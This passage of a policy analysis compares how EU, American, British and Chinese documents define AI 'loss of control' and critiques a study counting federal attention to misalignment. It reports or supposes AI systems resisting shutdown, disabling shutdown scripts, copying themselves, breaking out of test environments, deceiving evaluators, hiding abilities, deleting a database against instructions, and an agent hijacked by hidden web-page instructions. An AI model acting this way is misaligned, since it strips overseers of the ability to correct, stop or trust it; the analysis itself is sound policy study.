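- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

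These deadlines can produce odd results. A model that resists shutdown for an hour but does no damage would probably be a "near miss", which may require the company to revise its risk report on the model but doesn't trigger any of the four deadlines. If another company builds a hiring tool on the same model and the tool illegally discriminates, the fifteen-day deadline could apply. Self-copying is the only escape behaviour that the reporting deadlines mention by name.

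The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the Code's chairs say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chairs also warn that the Act's threshold of computing power might soon cover hundreds of models. A definition that a dozen large companies can discuss with regulators may work badly for a hundred small ones. The Commission's power to demand information or order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

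### Injury as the condition in California and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It deals with loss of control in two places. The first is its definition of "catastrophic risk", which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* quotes. The definition requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user, unsupervised cyberattacks, and expert help with weapons. This is another list that gives loss of control a separate entry, but this one sets an explicit and very high minimum level of harm.

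"Loss of control" also appears in the list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. A California State Assembly analysis gives the wording as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". According to Mayer Brown (2025), developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

According to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the incidents would be "carefully defined". Yet the law doesn't define "loss of control", so whether an incident counts depends mostly on the condition about injury. The harm must be physical, but it can be minor. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignores its operator and the robot breaks someone's finger, the developer probably has to report it, even if the operator stops the robot a second later. If a model copies itself to servers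 around the world and nobody can remove it, this clause doesn't apply until somebody is hurt. The law has no condition about regaining control, which is the main condition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

A separate clause requires developers to report some escapes that cause no harm. The model must have used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify because the agents tried to hide their cheating, but someone would still have to judge whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

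Two summaries of California's SB 53 loosen its wording, much as Julia Lopez's summary loosened the Bletchley Declaration's, and may give readers a different impression of the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the reportable event as a loss of control that results in injury "or major property damage". On that reading, a deleted database could count. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* shortens a model's evasion of control to "loss of developer control", a phrase that would also fit a stolen model.

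Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's clause on loss of control word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. New York's law also includes the evasion of control among catastrophic risks, but with a threshold of 100 people, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

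From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models that circumvent oversight. An outside auditor must check their compliance every year. Most of the Act will take effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

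### The Hawley-Blumenthal definition

On the day California's bill became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It contains one of the broadest definitions of loss of control in any official text. An AI system is in a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any one of seven things:

1. It acts against its instructions or programming. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database did this, and so does a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200.
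2. It "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". The rules can be about anything, from nuclear safety to spelling.
3. It changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation. This is closer to the narrow meaning, because a system that can rewrite one limit may be able to rewrite the others.
4. It operates beyond the scope that people intended. The scope of a general-purpose model is hard to state, since companies sell such models for almost any task.
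5. It pursues goals that people did not intend. This is misalignment, and it would include the game-playing system that went to the coin's old position.
6. It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms, as in the usual examples of active loss of control.
7. It "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last of the seven clauses mentions harm, and none mentions recovery. A defender of the bill could argue that the word "otherwise" in the last clause implies that the first six are also ways of being harmful to humanity, just as "theft, fraud or other crimes" implies that theft and fraud are crimes. That reading would turn a very broad definition into a fairly narrow one. It is possible but strained, because the senators could have put the harm condition at the beginning, where it would plainly have applied to all seven clauses.

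The phrase "designers or operators" causes a stranger problem when the two disagree. Suppose a developer's rules forbid a model to write malicious software, and a customer who operates the model orders it to write some. The model acts against an operator's instruction if it refuses and deviates from the designer's rules if it obeys. Read literally, the bill counts both as loss-of-control scenarios, even though the developer wanted the model to refuse.

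The definition also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Under the second clause, a bank that writes 200 rules for its chatbot creates 200 ways to lose control of it, and would create none by writing no rules. The safety constraints that engineers use in STAMP raise the same difficulty, but those engineers start with the losses they want to prevent, whereas the senators' second clause also covers rules that prevent no loss.

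The bill also has a separate list of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (deceiving designers or operators) and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. The breadth of this list doesn't explain the bill's broad definition of loss of control. Civil liberties have their own entry, which the senators could have kept while defining loss of control narrowly.

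### Four cases under two texts

Four hypothetical cases show how differently the Senate bill and California's law work. Each involves a frontier model and no physical injury.

In the first case, a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, although its operator's rules forbid this. In the second, an employee leaves a customer file on an unprotected server and a stranger downloads it. In the third, a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page follows them and sends the criminal its user's files. In the fourth, a model in ordinary use disables its shutdown command, and engineers need an hour to stop it.

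| Case | Loss-of-control scenario under Hawley-Blumenthal? | Reportable incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Yes, because it broke a rule | No |
| Leaked customer file | No, because no AI system misbehaved | No |
| Hijacked agent | Yes, because it acted against its operator's instructions | No |
| Model resisting shutdown | Yes, because it subverted a shutdown mechanism | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a material increase in catastrophic risk |

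Whether the hiring tool counts as a loss-of-control scenario under the bill depends on what its operators wanted. It counts if the unfairness was accidental. If the operators had asked for a tool that favours men, and its designers had no rule against that, the tool would have worked as requested and the bill's definition probably wouldn't apply. This makes some sense for a definition of control, but "loss of control" would be a poor name for unfairness.

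The Senate definition covers only cases in which an AI system acts, so it excludes the older privacy meaning of "loss of control", as in the example of the leaked file. If an AI agent had emailed the file to the stranger against its instructions, the first clause would apply.

The hijacked agent is the hardest case. Bollinger and colleagues would treat it as misuse because it is under the criminal's control rather than outside everyone's. The Senate bill's wording doesn't depend on whether someone else is in control. California's law doesn't specify whether losing control to a criminal counts, so if the criminal had made the agent change a hospital patient's dose and the patient had died, the developer would have to decide.

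The last row should most trouble people who fear AI escaping human control. The Senate bill's broad definition puts a model that resists shutdown in the same category as a biased hiring tool, while California's law may cover neither. Because of the California law's harm condition, a model that openly ignored a shutdown command, without deceiving anyone, would not be reportable there until it hurt someone, even though such a model is the central case of loss of control.

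The two texts date from the same day, so the contrast between them is not evidence that the meaning changed over time. American legislators used the phrase in very different ways from the start.

### Catching early signs

Stix and colleagues partly concede the best argument for the senators' broad definition, which is that small failures may be early signs of large ones. This argument fits the bill's purpose of testing models and gathering evidence for later laws. A memo from the senators' offices, which PYMNTS quoted from an Axios report, said the aim was to "collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". But the bill doesn't explain why its definition is so broad, so the early-warning argument is an inference about what its sponsors wanted.

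Other drafters have justified related rules by the need to learn of problems early. The Code of Practice asks companies to keep records before a serious incident happens, because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time they notice one. The findings in a separate Illinois General Assembly bill say that reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Both are good reasons to collect information early, but neither requires calling every early sign a loss of control. The Senate bill lists scheming and *attempted* incidents separately, which would already cover many of the most worrying signs.

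The breadth is less of a problem than it first appears, because the bill's duties apply to any system trained with enough computing power, however well it behaves. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request, but they would not have to report each broken rule. A company that refused to comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

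The breadth would instead affect the results. The programme is supposed to measure how likely each model is to cause an adverse incident. Every large model sometimes disobeys an instruction, so the probability of a loss-of-control scenario would be close to 100% for all of them, and Congress would learn nothing from the figure. Separate results for each of the seven clauses would be much more useful. If attempts to disable oversight rose from one test in 10,000 to one in 100, officials would want to know, even if the overall figure hadn't changed. The bill doesn't prevent the department from reporting results this way.

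All this remains hypothetical. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it there in mid-2026.

### Federal orders and the FRONTIER Act

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had used narrower wording. It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and how those models performed in safety tests. Its definition of such models gave "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" as an example of a serious risk. This wording covers a system that actively works against its overseers, but not one that is merely unreliable. Like the Seoul statement seven months later, it describes something a developer can test for.

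President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems, and linked this need to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in defence. "Control" in that passage means a technical property that engineers should improve, and the plan does not define "loss of control".

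The US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a newer proposal in the House of Representatives, follows California's definitions closely. Its July 2026 text, under the name of Representative Jay Obernolte, has the same four entries in its list of critical safety incidents, in the same order, but it shortens California's "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" to "loss of control of such model". The entry therefore no longer requires death or injury, and the bill's definitions section does not say what loss of control means.

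The House bill clearly descends from California's text, so the change looks like vertical creep, but it may affect only the duty and not the meaning of "loss of control". California's legislators needed the words about injury because a model can escape control without hurting anyone, so they must already have understood the phrase to cover harmless cases. The House bill would count those cases as incidents too. It also drops the injury condition from the entry on stolen or altered model weights, which suggests a deliberate decision to catch incidents earlier.

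Under the House bill, the model's hour-long resistance to shutdown would probably count as a critical safety incident, which is an improvement for anyone worried about escape. The deletion of the database and the hijacking of the agent might count too. Large developers would have to publish how they identify and respond to such incidents, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for those plans. Unless Congress added a definition, that official and the companies would have to work one out between them.

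## The wording of British and Chinese government documents

Britain and China have both revised their official wording on control of AI several times, so their documents are a fairer test of whether the meaning has shifted than texts by separate legislatures. But both governments also write about controlling technology for reasons unrelated to AI escaping human control. China's official English translations also make shifts harder to trace, because they sometimes change the term when the Chinese text keeps the same one.

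### Britain before the renaming

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a broadly capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's. The strategy did not call this risk "loss of control" and gave it very little space.

The white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, was mostly about ordinary regulation. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. The paper treated the autonomy of AI systems mainly as a legal problem, because it can be hard to say who is responsible for a decision that no person made. It mentioned extinction only as an example of an unlikely but very severe risk that officials should monitor.

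Seven months later, just before the Bletchley summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, with a separate section on loss of control. According to the paper, loss of control might be passive, with people handing over more and more important decisions to AI systems, or active, with future systems trying to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The paper mentions potentially catastrophic consequences but adds that experts disagree about them. It puts bias under societal harms and cyberattacks under misuse.

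The AI Safety Institute, which the government launched that November, planned to test models for abilities, such as deceiving people and copying themselves, that could leave overseers unable to constrain them. Early British documents therefore used "loss of control" fairly narrowly, only for losing control of an AI system or of decisions handed to one, though the loss didn't have to be permanent.

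### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

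Bias had previously been part of the institute's work on societal impacts, so the change narrowed the institute's scope, which should please anyone who fears that "safety" has come to cover too much. But the change did not affect the meaning of "loss of control", which British officials had never used to include bias.

The word "security" could have caused a different problem, because all the examples in the announcement involve people using AI systems to do harm. In each example, the system may be doing exactly what its user instructed. Someone who read only the announcement might have concluded that the institute had stopped working on the risk of systems escaping human control.

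The institute's new name does not accurately describe what its staff were doing. The research agenda it published in May 2025 included both alignment and control (keeping even misaligned systems safe), and each had its own team. In July, the institute and its partners offered £15 million for outside research on alignment. The new name probably made the work easier to defend in a government worried about crime and hostile states.

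In his annual speech in October 2025, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, separated loss of control from the agency's usual work on spies and terrorists. He first described how people already use AI, including terrorists to make propaganda and states to interfere in elections. He then turned to future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he wasn't forecasting a Hollywood film, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

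This is close to the wording of the Seoul ministerial statement. The AI system itself does the evading, and may do so without being told to. McCallum didn't specify how bad the result would be or whether people could recover from it. But if treating AI as a security matter had blurred the meaning of "loss of control" in Britain, the change should have been visible early on in a speech by the head of the security service.

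### The statement of 30 November 2026

Prime Minister Andy Burnham made control central to British policy when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is mostly MPs who chair other committees. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency.

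His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. People could lose control this way even if no system rebelled. If each model designs its successor faster than engineers can check the design, they will eventually be running a system they don't understand. A misaligned model might also pass its goals on to its successor.

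Burnham based the warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a four-page letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). He read its main conclusion to the committee. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that, if nothing changes, AI systems may improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also says that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

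The directors compared two speeds, which makes control a matter of degree. They wrote of "potentially significant consequences for harm", which is milder than the catastrophe officials had mentioned in 2023. Burnham used stronger language, calling it a "dangerous tipping point".

The closest thing to a definition in his statement is the first of four guardrails, under which "AI does what we want" and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. This combines alignment, human oversight and control. It is broad enough that a chatbot fails to meet it by ignoring a request for a short answer.

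A broad aim does less harm than a broad category of incident, however. A hospital can aim never to injure a patient without classing every bruise as a serious incident. The guardrail's breadth would become a problem if negotiators turned it into a reporting rule. The second guardrail expects developers to be "quick to report incidents", but Burnham didn't specify which incidents or how quickly. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may have to define both.

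The other guardrails are that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that AI is a force for good that stays out of the hands of "bad actors". So misuse is listed separately from control, as it was in 2023.

### A cyberattack under the same headline

Burnham's statement also covers an attack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline the week before. He said the attackers had probably used AI tools. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that authorities had not yet established who was responsible.

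The attack would be a loss of control, rather than just misuse, only if an agent had acted without anyone's instruction, as in the Hugging Face breach. Nobody in the government suggested that one had. Burnham brought up the attack after discussing the guardrails, as a reason to keep people safe at home. It is a separate topic in a long announcement, so the statement doesn't broaden the meaning of human control to include cyberattacks. A hurried reader could still think it does, because the page's headline is about humans remaining in control of AI.

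The practical measures are less balanced than the wording. Ministers promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will toughen the rules for services such as health, energy and water and extend them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. Organisations it covers will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers had brought the bill to Parliament a year earlier, so they can't have written it in response to self-improving AI. The statement sets no such deadline for AI developers. A hospital would be legally required to report a serious attack by an ordinary criminal, whereas a model that resisted shutdown inside a laboratory would count as an incident only under the second guardrail, if at all.

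The money is just as hard to assign to one purpose. The previous Spending Review had provided £200 million, and the Budget added another £500 million. The new money has to cover tests of frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, hospitals and schools. The Prime Minister's Office gives no breakdown, so the government could spend most of the new money on either hospital networks or tests for deception. ABC News puts the American AI institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain already spends on its own.

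Between October 2023 and November 2026, British officials changed how prominently they wrote about control more than what they meant by it. The subject was prominent at Bletchley, barely appeared in the announcement of February 2025, and was back at the top of the government's agenda by the end of 2026. The strongest evidence that the meaning broadened is that Burnham presented human control as a principle, where earlier officials had described its loss as a risk. He told MPs that Britain wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, which covers much that the officials of 2023 would not have called loss of control.

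### "Secure and controllable" in China

Chinese officials used the word "controllable" in technology policy well before chatbots became a concern. The National Security Law of 2015 calls for core network technology, critical infrastructure and important information systems to be *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable". Banking regulators had already told banks in 2014 that about three quarters of their information technology should be secure and controllable by 2019. They suspended the detailed rules in 2015, after foreign suppliers objected.

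The phrase reflected a worry that a foreign supplier might hide a back door in its products, or that a foreign government might cut off the supply. By this standard, an American server that followed every command could be judged uncontrollable, and a Chinese AI system that lied to its users could still pass.

*Shikong*, the usual Chinese term for loss of control, is an everyday word that people apply to cars and crowds as well as AI systems. Another Chinese expression contains the same character, *kong*, and both are often translated as some form of "control", so a careless search could easily mix them up.

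They have also become more similar, because officials now call AI itself controllable. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk management by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, quotes President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 on the need to make AI more secure, reliable, controllable and fair. Xi didn't specify whether the user, the developer or the state should control it.

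Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, suggest why Chinese officials may not feel much need to choose between the two meanings of "loss of control". They write that one of the Communist Party's fears is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party’s—control". An AI system that nobody can switch off is outside both human control and the party's control. The two meanings differ in cases like the foreign server, where people control the machine but the party may not control those people.

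### Two versions of China's framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the best Chinese series for tracing such changes. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework isn't binding, but it influences standards that may be. Sheehan and Singer think it is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries and companies, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic text.

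In the official English of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), "loss of control" is a fairly mundane problem, listed beside performance degradation and interruption, that improper use or an outside attack might cause in a self-driving car or a medical system. The framework uses a different word for the catastrophic scenario, which it describes in the last of its ethical risks. There, AI might become "uncontrollable in the future" by acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans.

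The first version already had both a broad and a narrow idea, with separate names in English. Data leaks, biased algorithms and AI-assisted cyberattacks each had their own entries and did not count as loss of control.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, gave *shikong* (loss of control) much more prominence. The committee, TC260, added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy use and preventing *shikong*. A researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). An appendix recommended that people keep the final say at critical stages, and the countermeasures included circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee also introduced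 a third category of risk, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, and a scale of five risk levels.

Secondary accounts can hide changes like these. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as already having the third category, including self-aware AI, but version 1.0 has only two categories.

In the new principle, *shikong* has a narrow meaning, since the committee wanted to prevent the kind that threatens "the survival and development of humanity". But one of the new entries concerns *shikong* of knowledge that extremists might obtain from a model about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this case, control over dangerous information has failed, although the model may have answered every question exactly as asked.

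By itself, this could be the everyday sense of the word, as when people lose control of their data. But in a later section, under a heading about international consensus on the risk of AI *shikong*, the committee called for tighter rules on the use of AI in weapons-related fields, to prevent misuse. That puts a terrorist's use of a system that follows its instructions under the heading of loss of control, which is a small but real case of horizontal creep.

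### What the English translation changes

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, prints passages of version 2.0 in both Chinese and English. The terms in the two languages don't match.

| What the Chinese literally means | Uses *shikong*? | English version |
|---|---|---|
| AI breaks away from human control | No | "loss of human control" |
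| Weapons knowledge and capabilities get out of control | Yes | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" |
| Out-of-control risks that threaten human survival | Yes | "uncontrolled risks" |
| Incidents in which AI gets out of control | Yes | "incidents where AI loses control" |

Searching the English passages for "loss of" and "control" would find only the first two, while searching the Chinese for *shikong* would find the last three but miss the first, which is the scenario of a self-aware AI competing with people for power. The third row matters most because it comes from the principle that sets the highest threshold for severity in these passages, and the English translation replaces the key term with a vague adjective.

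In the fourth row, the Chinese text describes people losing control of the AI, while the English describes the AI losing control, as a driver might lose control of a car, though it isn't clear of what. The English passage on weapons contains a plainer mistake. It warns of what could happen "without insufficient management", which literally means when management is sufficient.

Translation can also make a term's meaning appear to shift when it hasn't. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe the takeover scenario in nearly the same way, and both mention resources, self-copying, self-awareness and the pursuit of external power. Version 2.0 mainly adds the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. But the English wording changes from AI becoming "uncontrollable" to "loss of human control", so an analyst comparing the translations might wrongly conclude that a term for malfunctioning cars had expanded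 within a year to cover the end of human rule.

The Tsinghua glossary finds no established definition of AI *shikong* in Chinese writing, so it proposes one. An AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. Either condition is enough, so any unreliable system qualifies, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice. The glossary also lists the spread of weapons knowledge as a kind of AI loss of control. Its author, the legal scholar Li Qiang, doesn't write for the government, but officials who need a definition may well borrow his.

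Li suggests two tests from international law that could make the term more precise. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. Under these tests, OpenAI might have had overall control of its agents in the Hugging Face breach, since it built them and set their tasks, but not effective control of the break-in, which nobody had ordered.

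### Version 3.0 and the behaviour of agents

In September 2026 TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The fifth principle has the same Chinese heading as before, but the text under it has changed. In 2025 the committee promised to guard against *shikong* that threatens human survival. In 2026 it promised to strengthen the prevention of "prominent risks" such as the *shikong* of agents' behaviour, and to guard against abuse and malicious use.

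The same committee rewrote the same principle a year later and removed the condition on severity, which is the clearest broadening in either country's documents. The principle could now cover an agent that deletes a database, whereas before it covered only threats to humanity. The new wording resembles a definition of "behavioural loss of control" that the Tsinghua glossary quotes from a 2025 white paper on agents. That definition covers any departure from an agent's intended course that has unpredictable physical consequences.

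The reference to abuse is weaker evidence, because the heading covers both trustworthy use and the prevention of *shikong*, and abuse may fall under trustworthy use.

Elsewhere in version 3.0, the committee still calls for timely action against risks to human survival and for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that the speed and direction of its development might exceed what people can foresee and manage. About eleven weeks later, the British institute's directors told Burnham something very similar.

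The committee also wrote far more about misaligned behaviour than before, but mostly without the word *shikong*. An entry on behaviour that "deviates from expectations" covers models that obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports, in which some models disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task and others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The part on cybersecurity covers attacks that agents launch on their own initiative. *Shikong* appears instead in a passage about warehouse robots and drone swarms, where it means that a single machine has failed and might set off a chain of accidents.

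Counting the word in version 3.0 would therefore include the case of a faulty robot but miss that of a model that resists being switched off. The English contents page could also mislead readers, though less seriously, because it translates one Chinese term for a category of risk as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next, which makes one category look like two.

"Controllable" is also hard to count, because version 3.0 uses it in several senses. The committee wants AI to be secure and controllable, proposes a controllable "sandbox" in which companies can try out new products under supervision, and worries that models which resist shutdown make AI less controllable in operation. It puts its complaint that some countries cut off supplies of chips and software, the old concern behind "secure and controllable", in a separate entry under supply chains.

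Chinese coverage of the new version emphasised different parts of it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), singled out the risks from agents, which can now act in the physical world. The state broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) focused on polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the protection of personal information. It didn't mention *shikong*, though it ended with an expert's hope that AI would develop in a safe, reliable and controllable direction.

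## What counts across government documents show

The best evidence on how often governments raise loss of control comes from the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) measured how 684 federal documents cover 24 kinds of AI risk. It counts risks rather than phrases and has no category called "loss of control". The closest category is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or misalignment, which only 38 of the documents (5.6%) mention.

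### How the study counted

The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that holds AI laws, bills, regulations, executive orders and agency papers. Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose last major activity, such as introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls within those dates, but the FRONTIER Act is too recent.

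The scores came from an earlier MIT project, in which Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each document on each risk. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk. It scores 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. It scores 3 if it describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph.

The document also has to address the risk itself. A bill that creates an oversight board, for example, doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail. This rule should exclude many routine mentions of human oversight, which would otherwise inflate any count related to loss of control.

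Hung and colleagues report two figures for each risk. *Breadth* is the share of all documents that mention it, and *depth* is the share of those mentions that score 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it (breadth) | Mentions with detailed measures (depth) |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (22.0%) |
| Privacy | 184 (26.9%) | 48 (26.1%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (32.5%) |
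| Discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 (42.5%) |
| Loss of human agency | 64 (9.4%) | 16 (25.0%) |
| Misalignment | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (26.3%) |

Federal documents mention system security almost nine times as often as misalignment. But a document that does mention misalignment is about as likely to go into detail as one that mentions security or privacy. For every risk in the study, at least half of the documents that mention it don't discuss it in detail.

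The depth figure for misalignment could easily change, because it depends on ten documents. If the model had given four more documents a 3, depth would have been 37%, and misalignment would have looked unusually well covered. The rubric also has no obvious place for a short rule with legal force. For example, California's duty to report a loss of control that injures someone takes up one line. A federal bill with the same line would contain a specific measure, which is too much for a 2, but it would fall far short of a comprehensive procedure.

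### How the definition changes the count

The study doesn't measure loss of control directly, so any figure for it, including 5.6%, depends on which categories are counted.

The study's definition of misalignment covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. That would include a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions, so the category covers more than the narrow meaning of loss of control. Most of passive loss of control falls under a separate category, "loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and the systems' decisions reducing human control. Some of the abilities an escaping system would need, such as deception and copying itself, come under "dangerous capabilities", together with help for people who want to build weapons.

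The counts for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and human agency add up to 225 documents, but some documents may be counted more than once because a document can mention several risks. If every document on misalignment or human agency also mentioned dangerous capabilities, the number mentioning at least one of the three would be 123, or 18.0% of all documents. It would rise to 225, or 32.9%, if no document mentioned more than one. The true figure is probably well below 225, because a document about very advanced models is likely to raise several of these risks.

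Adding system security, which covers weaknesses that let people attack an AI system or steal data through it, raises the figure to somewhere between 48.5% and 81.4%.

An analyst could instead use the definition in the EU's Code of Practice, which includes the inability to "reliably direct" a model. The study has a category for systems that fail to perform reliably, which 261 documents mention. Combining it with only the misalignment category gives between 38.2% and 43.7% of documents. Taking the word "reliably" at face value would therefore raise measured attention to loss of control about sevenfold in the same set of documents.

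Two officials could therefore cite the same study to Congress, one saying that about half of federal AI documents address loss of control and the other saying that one in 18 does.

Adding AI-assisted cyberattacks raises a further problem, because the study's appendix swaps two definitions. It prints the definition of weapons and cyberattacks next to the count for fraud (160), and the definition of fraud next to the count for weapons and cyberattacks (112). This is probably only a mistake made in preparing the table, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the two counts are swapped as well.

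### What counts as one document

A single law can account for several of the 684 documents. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that when a large law covers AI among other subjects, the archive lists its AI provisions separately. The main example is the annual National Defense Authorization Act. If one of these acts had 30 AI provisions, it could enter the count 30 times, while a short bill entirely about AI systems escaping control would enter it once. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they gave a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive action.

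This method favours subjects that defence committees write about. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* looked at 147 AI-related provisions and laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from defence acts. Security was the most common risk-related tag, followed by reliability and safety. "Safety" here includes ensuring that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS, which has little to do with keeping AI under human control.

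The 684 documents also include many bills that never became law. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) searched almost 83,000 bills from the last six Congresses and found 558 with AI-related titles, of which 14 had been enacted. That is fewer than the 147 enactments counted over a shorter period because Congress mostly legislates on AI inside larger laws whose titles don't mention it.

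Hung and colleagues describe what they measured as "documentary attention". The term is apt because a bill about rogue AI counts as much as a binding rule, even if the senator who introduced it knew it wouldn't pass. Security also leads among the laws that Congress enacted, so unpassed bills don't explain why it comes first. It is less clear how often those laws mention misalignment, since it isn't one of the three leading tags.

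AGORA leaves out general laws that apply to AI without addressing it directly, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This omission probably affects the counts for discrimination and privacy much more than the count for misalignment. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool may be breaking a decades-old law, but few old laws address machines that pursue their own goals. Comparing 12.7% with 5.6% may therefore understate how much better the law covers discrimination than misalignment.

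### How far to trust the coder

The MIT project chose its language model after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, whose researchers took part. This was a reasonable way to pick a tool, but a poor test of whether it can recognise a rare subject. If misalignment appears in 5.6% of documents, there is about a 70% chance that none of six documents picked at random would mention it.

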